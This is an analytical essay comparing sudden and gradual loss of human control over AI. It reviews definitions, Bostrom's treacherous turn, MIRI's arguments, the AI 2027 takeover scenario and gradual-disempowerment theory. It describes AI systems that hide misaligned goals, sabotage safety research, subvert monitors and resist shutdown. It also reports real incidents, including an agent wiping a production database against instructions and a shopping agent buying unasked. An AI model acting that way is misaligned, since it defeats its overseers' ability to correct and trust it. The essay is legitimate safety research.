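# Gradual and sudden loss of control over AI, and what each implies for pauses and international response

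## What it means to lose control of AI

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the science by 96 experts, traces this worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who were among the founders of computing. Researchers who take it seriously disagree about how it would happen. Some picture a short episode in which a powerful system escapes its developer's control and nobody can stop it. Others picture people gradually handing work and decisions to AI over years, until they can no longer take them back. Which of these people have in mind affects what they want from a pause in AI development or a treaty.

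### What control consists of

An AI model is a program that developers create largely by having it learn from data. An AI system combines one or more models with the parts that make them usable, such as an interface and content filters. Developers do not write out a model's behaviour line by line and cannot fully predict it. Much therefore depends on what people can do once the system is running. Bengio defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways.

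Imagine a company that runs an electricity grid with the help of an AI system. Its engineers can direct the system if it does what they tell it to do. They can correct it if they can change its behaviour after a fault and the change holds. They can shut it down if every copy stops when they switch it off. They can do without it if the power stays on afterwards. This last ability is easy to overlook because it depends on the company and its staff, so testing the software would not reveal it. If the people who once balanced the grid by hand have all retired, nobody will dare to use the off switch, even though it still works. A society's dependence on AI systems is the degree to which it can no longer do without them unless it suffers losses it would not accept.

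Safety engineers think of control as a loop. A controller sends commands to a process, sensors report what the process is doing, and the controller adjusts its next command to keep the process within safe limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this model to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They observe that an AI system can be either the process that people supervise or the controller that makes the decisions, and that the loop can fail even when every part works as designed, because the parts can interact in dangerous ways.

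### Misalignment, and active and passive loss

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. The term describes behaviour and does not imply consciousness. Bengio gives two main causes. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, human raters under time pressure scored a system's summaries of texts. During training, the summaries became more convincing but less true, and often included invented quotations that the raters took for real. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from good feedback. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, where the coin was at first always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

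The concern about losing control depends on a further step in the argument, since neither failure threatens control by itself. Most goals are easier to achieve when no overseer can interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have an incentive to evade oversight or prevent its own shutdown. Some mathematical models support this reasoning, but Bengio points out that key models falsely assume a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any of the possible ways.

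People can also lose control of AI without misalignment. Someone might instruct a system to resist interference, whether to cause harm or because they believe AI should succeed humanity. Or people might stop supervising a system that does what they asked.

Bengio calls this last possibility passive loss of control. People delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Part of the evidence comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite signs that it is wrong. Competition can also push a company or government to delegate more than it would like. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine control, for example by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Most research so far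 has focused on active loss.

Loss of control can be active or passive, depending on what the AI systems do to human control, and sudden or gradual, depending on how long it takes. These are separate distinctions, although active loss is often sudden and passive loss is often gradual. Barrett and colleagues sort the literature by each of them, and also by whether anyone intended the loss. The terms are not standardized, and some writers call the sudden form "decisive" and the gradual form "accumulative".

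### Four definitions of the loss

The best-known definitions of loss of control sound alike but cover different cases. Bengio describes AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". A year later, in the second edition of the same report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) replaced that phrase with the requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

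The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to companies that provide the most advanced models, defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model. The chapter is part of a Code of Practice that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI.

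*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the newest of the four, is a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It keeps the "no clear path" wording and adds that loss of control covers both passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

| Definition | Speed of the loss | Chance of regaining control | Room for gradual loss |
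|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 | Not specified | No clear path | Yes, as passive loss, though most of the analysis concerns active loss |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Not specified | Extremely costly or impossible | Little: a footnote limits the section to active loss |
| European Commission, 2025 | Not specified | No condition, so the loss may be reversible | None explicit |
| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | Not specified | No clear path | Yes, in so many words |

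None of the four definitions specifies how quickly control must be lost, so whether gradual loss counts depends on the surrounding text. The grid company from the earlier example has a clear path to regaining control, because it can switch the system off, but it can't accept the consequences of doing so. The wording in the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* fits that predicament better than the 2025 wording does. Yet the 2025 edition discusses passive loss under the heading of loss of control, while in the 2026 edition Bengio and colleagues set it aside in a footnote, adding that a section on human autonomy "partly" discusses similar scenarios.

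That section is mostly about individuals. It covers whether people who lean on chatbots think less critically, whether they accept a machine's mistakes, and whether some of them grow emotionally dependent on AI companions. Society as a whole comes up in a passage on gaps in the evidence, where Bengio and colleagues mention that effects on individuals could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold. They call such possibilities "highly speculative". The 2026 edition therefore covers some of the ingredients of passive loss but does not really address passive loss itself. Its conditions for a loss of control are that AI systems have sufficient capabilities, that they have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and that people deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. A society that slides into dependence could lose control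 even if its AI systems had no such propensity.

The EU definition has a different problem. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, observe that, read literally, it already covers things that happen today. One AI coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing, so its users plainly could not "reliably direct" it. Stix and colleagues think the drafters meant something graver, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. That seems right, but a higher bar for severity does not extend the definition to gradual loss. The sources of risk the Code lists, such as deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in goals, are nearly all things a model might do.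 The list does not include human over-reliance. It is not exhaustive, so over-reliance could be read into it, but the obligations would still fall on each provider for its own models, and a dependence that built up across many companies' products would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

Casper and Mindermann say most clearly that loss of control could also come about through gradual, systemic changes in which AI systems acquire more and more economic, cultural and governmental influence. They cite Kulveit and colleagues, whose 2025 theory of "gradual disempowerment" is the best-known account of gradual loss. They discuss this only briefly, however, and most of their advice on assessing the risk concerns what AI systems can do to evade or undermine control. In July 2026, they judged that current capabilities were still insufficient for a loss of control, although evidence of the relevant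 abilities was growing.

Definitions vary even more outside these four documents, and Stix and colleagues collect several more. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count it as loss of control when a system merely "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". A definition from RAND, an American research institute, requires that the failure of oversight lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. It is better to leave catastrophe out of the definition, because how bad a loss would be is a separate question from whether it has occurred. As Bengio remarks, computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet, so people can lose control of something and still avoid disaster.

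### Apollo Research's three degrees

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events into three degrees, based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones back up.

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of severity and reserve the term "loss of control" for the two more severe ones. The mildest, a deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. For example, an OpenAI shopping agent bought an item when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow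 drastically before people manage to take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and the standard example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues based the scale on a review of 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost, which they used to measure both severity and persistence. The estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, a figure derived from the US government's threshold for a cyberattack of national significance, so none of the 12 counted as deviation. They classed eight as bounded and four as strict.

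Twelve scenarios is a small sample, and the method has a weakness that matters for gradual loss of control. For each scenario, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence, a choice they acknowledge and consider reasonable for these cases. Because the two measures therefore always rise together, the graph cannot show an event that does little visible damage but is almost impossible to reverse. Early gradual loss might be such an event. An economy could keep growing while the people in it lost their say over how it ran, and an estimate of economic damage would not capture that loss.

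Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature". They do warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to identify when control was lost. They also describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems already have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. But their three degrees classify loss of control by outcome, and a sudden loss and a gradual one could have the same outcome.

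### Pauses and limits

Debates about loss of control often involve two kinds of restraint that are easy to confuse. A capability pause stops developers from building stronger AI models but leaves existing models in use. The grid company could keep its AI system and even give it more to do, but no developer could train a stronger successor. A deployment limit restricts where and how people may use existing models. The company might have to get a human engineer's approval before the system cut power to a district, but developers could still build whatever models they liked.

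Stix and colleagues mostly propose limits on deployment. Governments and companies would forgo some uses of AI in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure and the military. Where they do use AI, they would give it only the tools, resources and authority that the task requires. A practical advantage of these limits is that they don't require knowing which capabilities would make a model dangerous, a question on which researchers have not reached consensus. But Bengio and colleagues note that keeping AI out of critical environments may mean giving up some of its benefits, while using it there may raise the risk if safeguards prove inadequate.

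A pause therefore affects how strong the models are, while a limit affects the role that people give them. How much each would help depends on how control would be lost.

A sudden loss of control happens in one short episode, after which humans can no longer stop the AI. A gradual loss happens through many small transfers of work, decisions and influence to AI, none of them decisive alone.

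## How control could be lost suddenly

In most accounts of sudden loss of control, an AI system quickly gains new abilities and pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It behaves well while people can still correct it. Once it is likely to succeed, it acts against them, and they find they can no longer stop it.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), calls this switch the treacherous turn. Bostrom imagines a future in which smarter machines prove safer for a long time. Self-driving cars crash less often as their software improves, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. Researchers then build a much more general system, test it in a sealed computing environment, see only good behaviour and let it out. The tests mislead them because a weak system with the wrong goals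 would behave well too.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the research site Alignment Forum, argues that an AI system's incentives change as it becomes more powerful. A weak system gets more from cooperating with people than from fighting them, and it has reason to look friendly while they can still shut it down. A strong system can take what it wants by force and resist attempts to shut it down.

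Bostrom adds two variants that don't depend on the system behaving well to survive. In one, it deliberately malfunctions in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it afterwards. They switch it off but put more trust in its successor, which has similar goals. In the other, the system's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first the best way to do so is to give good answers and earn money. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have exposed this plan because the system had not yet formed it.

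A system that turns on people must be strong enough to succeed. Bostrom calls this strength a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources for complete world domination. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, breaks Bostrom's argument into three theses. One is that the first superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could gain a decisive strategic advantage because it came first. Another is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The third is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running.

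The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, makes the best-known current version of this case. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) compares future AI with the chess program Stockfish, which always plays to win but changes its plan when an opponent blocks it. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects will have to work like this, and will therefore treat people who try to shut it down or change its goals as obstacles. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively in the near term.

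### A Chinese description of a sudden leap

Chinese policy advisers described a similar scenario in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, released in September 2025 by two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) quotes the framework's passage on loss of control in Chinese and English. The English version warns that AI may undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that enable it to acquire outside resources, copy itself and become self-aware, after which it might seek power and compete with humanity for control. The Chinese version makes a slightly weaker claim, that such a leap is not ruled out. The framework treats self-awareness as part of the danger, whereas the scenarios described by Bostrom and MIRI require only a capable system with the wrong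 goals. The passage also does not mention a system hiding its aims, so it has no counterpart to the treacherous turn.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, note that the framework is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks. They add that political censorship has so far been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. They still consider the framework a useful guide to Chinese thinking, because its main audience seems to be Chinese regulators and developers. Its countermeasures include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the change in core objective, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, a "major leap".

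### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a sudden loss of control month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its model Agent-3 writes code better than any human. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and runs as 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks far more than honesty, and Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself instead of to the company.

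In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's testers find that its model Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, which suggests that it has been secretly sabotaging that research. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. By November Agent-4 has built Agent-5, which wins over politicians and generals with excellent advice. The scenario describes December 2027 as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. In mid-2030 Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. AI 2027 also has a second ending, in which the company slows down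 and humans stay in control.

Eli Lifland and his co-authors never thought the exact sequence in *AI 2027* likely. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine. When the scenario was published, he and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match human abilities in general, and their median forecasts were somewhat later.

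They have since moved their dates later, then earlier again. In July 2025 they moved their median date for superhuman coding a year and a half later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* from the AI Futures Project (2026), the organisation behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

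In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had not predicted until five months later. They now expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development, a leading company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

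These revisions all concern when AI will have the abilities the story requires. They are not evidence about whether a system would hide its aims or turn on its developers, and the forecast dates could prove right without either happening.

### The argument in four premises

Taken together, Bostrom's and MIRI's reasoning comes to this:

1. AI systems gain dangerous abilities before anyone understands them.
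2. A system with unintended goals has an incentive to hide them.
3. One failure is enough for humans to lose control.
4. Humans get no second attempt.

Critics have a serious objection to each.

### Premise 1: abilities before understanding

*The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who compares designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. The resulting systems are too complicated for anyone to follow, and developers struggle to predict what the next model will be able to do.

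MIRI adds that AI will not stay near human level for long. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, engineers can enlarge a system by connecting more chips, and AI that improves AI could speed up its own development. Within a year, AI for the board game Go went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest.

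In a forum discussion of *The Problem*, a critic objected that Go is a hand-picked example, because AI had not leapt from bare competence to outclassing everyone in chess, mathematics or programming. AI of roughly human ability might therefore be around for several years before anything vastly stronger, and people could use it for safety work. The critic thought that a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the document conceded that it exaggerated the speed, but doubted that three years would change the conclusion. Another commenter thought that people who count on such a window are too sure of what it will look like.

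Even if AI's abilities improve gradually, they can grow faster than our understanding of them if research into how AI works is slower still. But this is less likely than with a sudden jump, because gradual improvement gives that research a chance to catch up. Much therefore depends on how fast AI is improving.

### Premise 2: an incentive to hide

Training selects for behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but gave humans a taste for sugar and fat. That taste stopped serving its purpose when people invented junk food. A model with unintended goals would have reason to hide them, since its developers would retrain it if they knew. Hiding them might not take much intelligence, since even fairly unintelligent people manage to "lay low and act nice". MIRI also cites a January 2024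 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model kept the instructions secret during evaluations and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie.

The best reply to the argument for sudden loss is that deceiving a developer should take less ability than taking over the world. Weak systems should therefore try deception first and fail, and developers can use those failures to find remedies. A critic in the discussion of *The Problem* saw no particular reason why the remedies should suddenly stop working at exactly the level of ability where a takeover becomes possible. MIRI answers that training a model out of suspicious reasoning may only hide the reasoning, and that observers tend to dismiss early, clumsy deception as harmless.

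The critic's point is strong against a system that has plotted since it was weak, but weaker against the system with the happy sponsor, which had nothing to hide until it was already very capable. MIRI's own account of today's training gives another reason for doubt. MIRI says this training encourages separate pieces of behaviour more than it produces a consistent agent, and a system that was only a set of habits would have no long-term aim to conceal. MIRI expects this to change because customers want AI that can carry out long projects, which require persistence. That forecast is reasonable, but it makes the premise a claim about future systems, which experiments on present ones can only partly test.

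### Premise 3: one failure is enough

A single misaligned system with a decisive strategic advantage could take control even if every other system worked as intended. Its developers could prevent this by burying it without a network connection, but then they could not use it. MIRI observes that people build AI to affect the world and give it the access it needs to do so.

There is some historical reason to doubt that anyone can get so far ahead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not dominate the world, though people still argue about whether it could have if it had been ruthless enough. Rival AI systems might hold a rogue one in check. AI could also help with defence. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* includes the counterargument that AI will probably speed up how dangers are detected and dealt with, as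 well as the dangers themselves.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a further scenario from AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind. Rivals protect people only if their AI systems are aligned with human interests. In *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned, and they make a deal with each other at the expense of the humans in both countries.

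Defence by AI has a similar weakness. AI Impacts compares the problem of speed to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver reacts. Even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to press them. If only AI can respond quickly enough, people must rely on the defending systems without checking each decision, and those systems might also be misaligned.

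So the premise is too strong if it means that one bad system among many good ones would always prevail. It is more plausible if many systems share the same failure, which could easily happen when companies train their models in similar ways.

### Premise 4: no second attempt

Engineers usually get AI to work by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. MIRI argues that they cannot do this when a failure would wipe out the people who would learn from it. They would have to succeed on the "first critical try", using methods tested only on weaker systems.

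A defender of *The Problem* argued that slower progress would not remove the problem, comparing AI to a dragon being raised by a city. Its keepers can learn a great deal while it is a baby, but once it is strong enough to burn the city, everything they have learned has to hold for an animal they have never handled. This is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, and whether the city has one dragon or a hundred.

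Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted by a commenter, accepts that there is a first critical try but denies that people can learn nothing useful before it. Another critic remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. How much people can learn from a test depends on how much changes between the test and the real thing. Manufacturers learn a lot from crash tests because the cars on the road are almost exact copies of the ones they crashed. Satellites are harder to test because engineers can put the parts in a vacuum chamber but cannot remove gravity.

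The defender responded with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change when AI becomes able to take over. Careful people might see early signs of twelve and foresee another six, but the remaining six would still surprise them. These numbers are invented, so they illustrate the worry without supporting it. The critic more usefully distinguished between systems that actively work against their testers and systems that do not. A system working against its testers will behave well until it can win, so a clean record is very little evidence of safety. If a system is not working against its testers, experience with weaker systems is much better evidence. The argument that there would be no second attempt therefore rests heavily on the premise that a misaligned system would hide its aims.

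It also rests on the defender's doubt that companies would stop long enough to use what they had learned, even if another two years of testing would solve the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, makes the related point that the less time there is between the first serious warnings and highly capable systems, the less those warnings can influence research and policy.

### What is sudden about sudden loss

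In *AI 2027*, humans quickly lose the ability to stop the AIs, and the AIs gain the ability to stop humans, though very little in the scenario happens overnight. Agent-4 spends weeks designing its successor, Agent-5, which then gains influence by being useful. After losing control, humans live in growing comfort for more than two years before the killing starts.

In October 2027, one committee can vote to take Agent-4 out of use. In December, Agent-5 might already be able to launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it limits itself to ordinary politics. By mid-2028, Agent-5 has completely subverted the system that monitors it, and the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. They remain formally in charge, and major decisions still require their permission, but they can no longer enforce a refusal.

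A loss of control can therefore be sudden even if the preparation takes months and the consequences take years to appear. It can also go unnoticed. In the scenario, the economy is booming when control is lost, and the people who predicted disaster are being ridiculed.

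## How control could be lost gradually

In *AI 2027*, the authorities stay in office after they have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that a whole civilisation could reach much the same position if AI simply became a cheaper or better substitute for people at almost everything they do, including work, decisions, art and companionship. In their account, no AI system has to plot this outcome, leap ahead of the others or turn on its developers. Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* contains an earlier version of the idea.

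### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today largely because they need people, and not only because of laws, elections and good intentions. Employers pay people because nothing gets made without them. A government has reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated because it depends on taxes on their work and needs many of them to staff its offices and army. A culture dies out unless people pay attention to it and pass it on.

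AI could remove that need. Companies that replaced their staff would undercut those that did not, and armies that waited for human judgement would lose to faster ones. Managers who preferred to keep people on would face pressure to let them go, and competitors would eventually displace those who refused. This pressure could start before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working without AI will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants, and that the work of these teams might already drift from the values of people working without AI.

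In the economy, people would lose their wages and their say in what companies make and where money goes. In politics, ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, until human approval became a formality. In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson disputes much of the theory but agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that beliefs that harm people can spread without an important check once machines do the work. Until now, a group whose beliefs made its members unproductive, or got them killed, lost out to other groups.

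People can try to use one of these systems to correct another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues expect the resulting loss of human influence to be global and permanent. They think it could end in extinction, because an economy run by AI would have other uses for the land, energy and resources that people need. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent this loss of influence.

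Everything here rests on the claim about need. If institutions serve people mainly for other reasons, removing the need would do limited damage.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Taxes offer the simplest example of how a government could come to depend less on its people's work. In a made-up example, a government collects and spends 10 billion crowns a month. At first, 8 billion comes from taxes on wages and 2 billion from taxes on company profits. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work, and taxes on wages bring in 1 billion while taxes on the profits of AI companies bring in 9 billion. Neither total revenue nor the constitution has changed.

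Suppose every worker goes on strike and the government has 24 billion crowns in reserve. In the early economy, the strike costs the government at least 8 billion a month, so the reserve lasts three months at most. It would probably run out sooner, because companies without workers make little profit to tax. Twenty years later, the same strike costs 1 billion a month, so the reserve lasts two years. The strikers would run out of money long before then, and AI would keep the trains and power stations running.

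Suppose that one AI company pays 3 billion crowns of the monthly tax on profits. If its directors threaten to move its data centres abroad, they put three times as much revenue at risk as a strike by the entire workforce would, so even an honest finance minister might give their concerns priority over the workers'.

Suppose every citizen still has a vote, officials still count the votes honestly, and a party wins an election by promising to double the tax on AI profits and share the money among households. In the early economy, a government that ignored the result would have risked a ruinous strike, which police and soldiers might have refused to put down. Twenty years later, the economy can withstand a strike, and AI may do much of the policing. A government that tried to keep the promise would also face the companies' threat to leave. Law and habit still give the vote some force, perhaps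 a great deal, but voters have little other leverage if law and habit weaken.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the AI case to rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work, and argues that this weakens their incentive to look after their people. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because it already was one when it found the oil. But AI could weaken the incentive further than oil does, because every oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and a state with capable AI might not.

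### How much need is enough

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, mathematically models the role of AI's need for people. People and AI bargain over one unit of resources, with people getting a share *x* and the AI getting 1 − *x*. If people receive enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going, the AI is fully productive. If they do not, it produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could with the same resources. The AI depends on people completely when θ is 0 and not at all when θ is 1.

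Suppose the AI gives no weight to human welfare. Its output is proportional to 1 − *x* if it pays people the share *x*, and to θ if it pays them nothing. It therefore gains from paying them only while *x* is less than 1 − θ.

If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people in Mohseni's model need a quarter of the total to be as well off as they were before AI, assuming that a quarter is also enough to keep their labour and institutions going. The AI will give them a quarter as long as θ, the fraction of its full output that it could produce alone, is below 0.75. Once θ reaches 0.8, it would give them at most 20%, and they would be worse off than before AI existed. They might still accept the deal peacefully, because refusing could leave them even worse off.

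The result of this calculation depends on how much the AI needs people, not on how capable it is, because extra capability multiplies its output by the same factor with or without human help. People's only other leverage is the damage they can do if bargaining fails. If the AI no longer needed them at all, they would have to be able to threaten more than a quarter of its potential output, in this example, to keep their old standard of living. As the AI's output grows, any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of it.

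Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI may continue to depend on them. The model also treats AI as a party with its own goals, which Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require. But Mohseni adds that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. The model then describes ordinary people bargaining with the owners of AI, much as the strikers do in the tax example.

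### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another slow route to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. Under her decisive hypothesis, AI instead causes the catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the actions of a misaligned superintelligence.

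Her main illustration is a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack networked household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth.

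Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI trading had already made unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes because conditions have changed so much. Governments are absorbed in their own crises and cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

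Kasirzadeh distinguishes the decisive and accumulative hypotheses by the source of the disruption, how it spreads and how the catastrophe develops. The last column describes Kulveit and colleagues' theory under the same three headings.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption | Many AI systems that do useful work |
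| Spread | Rapidly through the whole world, because the system reaches everything critical | Along particular links between groups of institutions | Through competition, and between the economy, culture and the state |
| Development | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Disruptions interact and wear down resilience until a trigger brings collapse | Influence passes from people to AI, perhaps with no collapse at all |

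Writers sometimes merge accumulative risk with gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with weakening resilience and a critical event, but then illustrates it with AI displacing human labour, as in gradual disempowerment. Yet each could happen without the other. A country could have reliable power, stable markets and contented citizens while those citizens lost all influence over how it was run. In the perfect storm scenario, the world could collapse while people were still in charge of their AI systems, both nominally and in practice, although many of those systems would lose power when the grid failed. Accumulative risk can therefore lead to a catastrophe caused by AI without people losing control of AI.

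Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points out how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast disruption can spread, but it is an awkward example of an unrecoverable collapse because economies recovered. She also considers the objection that such a complicated process is impossible to predict, and answers that researchers could simulate it and monitor its critical thresholds. She leaves it to others to set those thresholds, so for now it would be hard to tell whether the world was approaching one.

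### Would AI advisers warn their owners?

Davidson asks how gradual disempowerment could happen to the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If researchers have solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them, each leader can have a truthful AI adviser, far more intelligent than any human, that would warn them if they were about to lose control. The leaders are few enough to negotiate a way out, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them agree.

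He concludes that convincing versions of the theory either depend on misaligned AI or describe power concentrating among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replied that the outcome depends on whom an aligned AI serves. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, its ministers may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which citizens and other parts of the state would resist. Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people control large states and companies even now, because the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation more than it serves them. Davidson asked why officials would not see the problem coming and change the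 systems' goals. They probably would if it arrived all at once, but if it took thirty years, each official might inherit an arrangement that looked normal.

Another defender of the theory imagined two competing groups, each with an AI. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible within a week. The other gives the same instruction but insists on remaining in charge. The defender predicted that the reckless group would win, but that its humans would lose power. A critic answered that an aligned AI could compete just as hard for the cautious group and still let its humans decide how to use what it gained, since keeping them safe and informed would take very few resources.

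The two sides disagree about whether caution makes a group lose power once or continually. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cautious group gives up 10% of its relative power once, while it makes sure that its AI is aligned. It can carry on with the remaining 90%. If it instead gives up 2% of its remaining power every month because each new generation of AI needs fresh checks, it has less than a third left after five years. The critic has the better case if alignment can be solved for good, and Kulveit and colleagues do if it has to be solved again for every stronger model.

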